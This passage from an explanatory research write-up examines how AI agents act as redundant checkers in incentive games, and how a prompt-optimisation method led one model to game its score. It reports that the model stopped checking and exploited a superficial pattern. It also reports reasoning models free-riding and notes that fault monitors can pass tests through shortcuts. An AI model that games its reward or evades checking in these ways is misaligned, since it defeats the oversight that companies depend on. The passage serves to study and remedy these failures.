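OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost always maximised its own payoff. It never checked when checking was slightly unprofitable and always checked when it was slightly profitable. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved similarly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 also switched near the predicted point on average, but it checked in 46% of the cases where checking reduced its own payoff. Anthropic's Fable 5 did so in 98% of such cases. Both Anthropic models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and in their explanations they sometimes prioritised protecting the other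 agent.

A company that wants careful checking might prefer a model that checks at its own expense, but one test of a model's generosity may be a poor guide to how it will behave in a slightly different task. Fable behaved differently when it had to play the whole game without a scripted partner. It checked 56% of the time when checking was free and only 6% when it cost 0.15, and the team never succeeded at any of the costs tested. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, where each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot.

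For a model like Sol, a high stated payoff is enough and costs the company nothing, because the points don't have to be worth anything. However, none of these experiments measures how the payoff has to grow with the number of redundant monitors. Testing that would require a version of the game in which any one of several agents can prevent the error, with the stated bonus and team size varied separately.

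### Does a trained model pursue its reward?

One objection to using incentive theory here is that a trained model may not act to obtain reward. Training makes some behaviour more common, and may give the model a habit of checking, a goal of seeming careful, or some other trait that happened to earn high scores. The model receives no reward after training ends. Rauba and colleagues also cite evidence that language-model agents sometimes pursue goals that nobody gave them.

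The calculations about learning don't depend on what the model wants, because they describe how much evidence training provides for preferring one behaviour to another. That evidence is weak in a redundant team. The objection matters even less for a vendor, because the firm that decides which model to run does want money.

But the objection does apply to what happens after training. Rewarding results reinforces whatever produced them, which may not be checking. Malenfant showed this with GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score, without changing its weights. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 went from succeeding in 22% of games to 100%, while its rate of checking fell from 51% to almost zero. In these games the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, and the new instructions were to avoid that option. The team's success rate fell to 12.5% when Malenfant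 removed this pattern, and to zero when he reversed it.

Monitors trained on planted faults could fail in the same way. If every planted fault is in a recently edited file, a monitor can earn a perfect score by flagging recent edits, and the company will discover the problem only when a real fault appears somewhere else.

Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, uses sets of games that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearances can win them all. It gives credit for checking only if checking improves the result in every game of the set. With instructions produced this way, Muse checked every time and the team always succeeded, even after Malenfant removed or reversed the pattern. A company could similarly give monitors pairs of changes, only one of them faulty, that look alike until somebody runs the right test.
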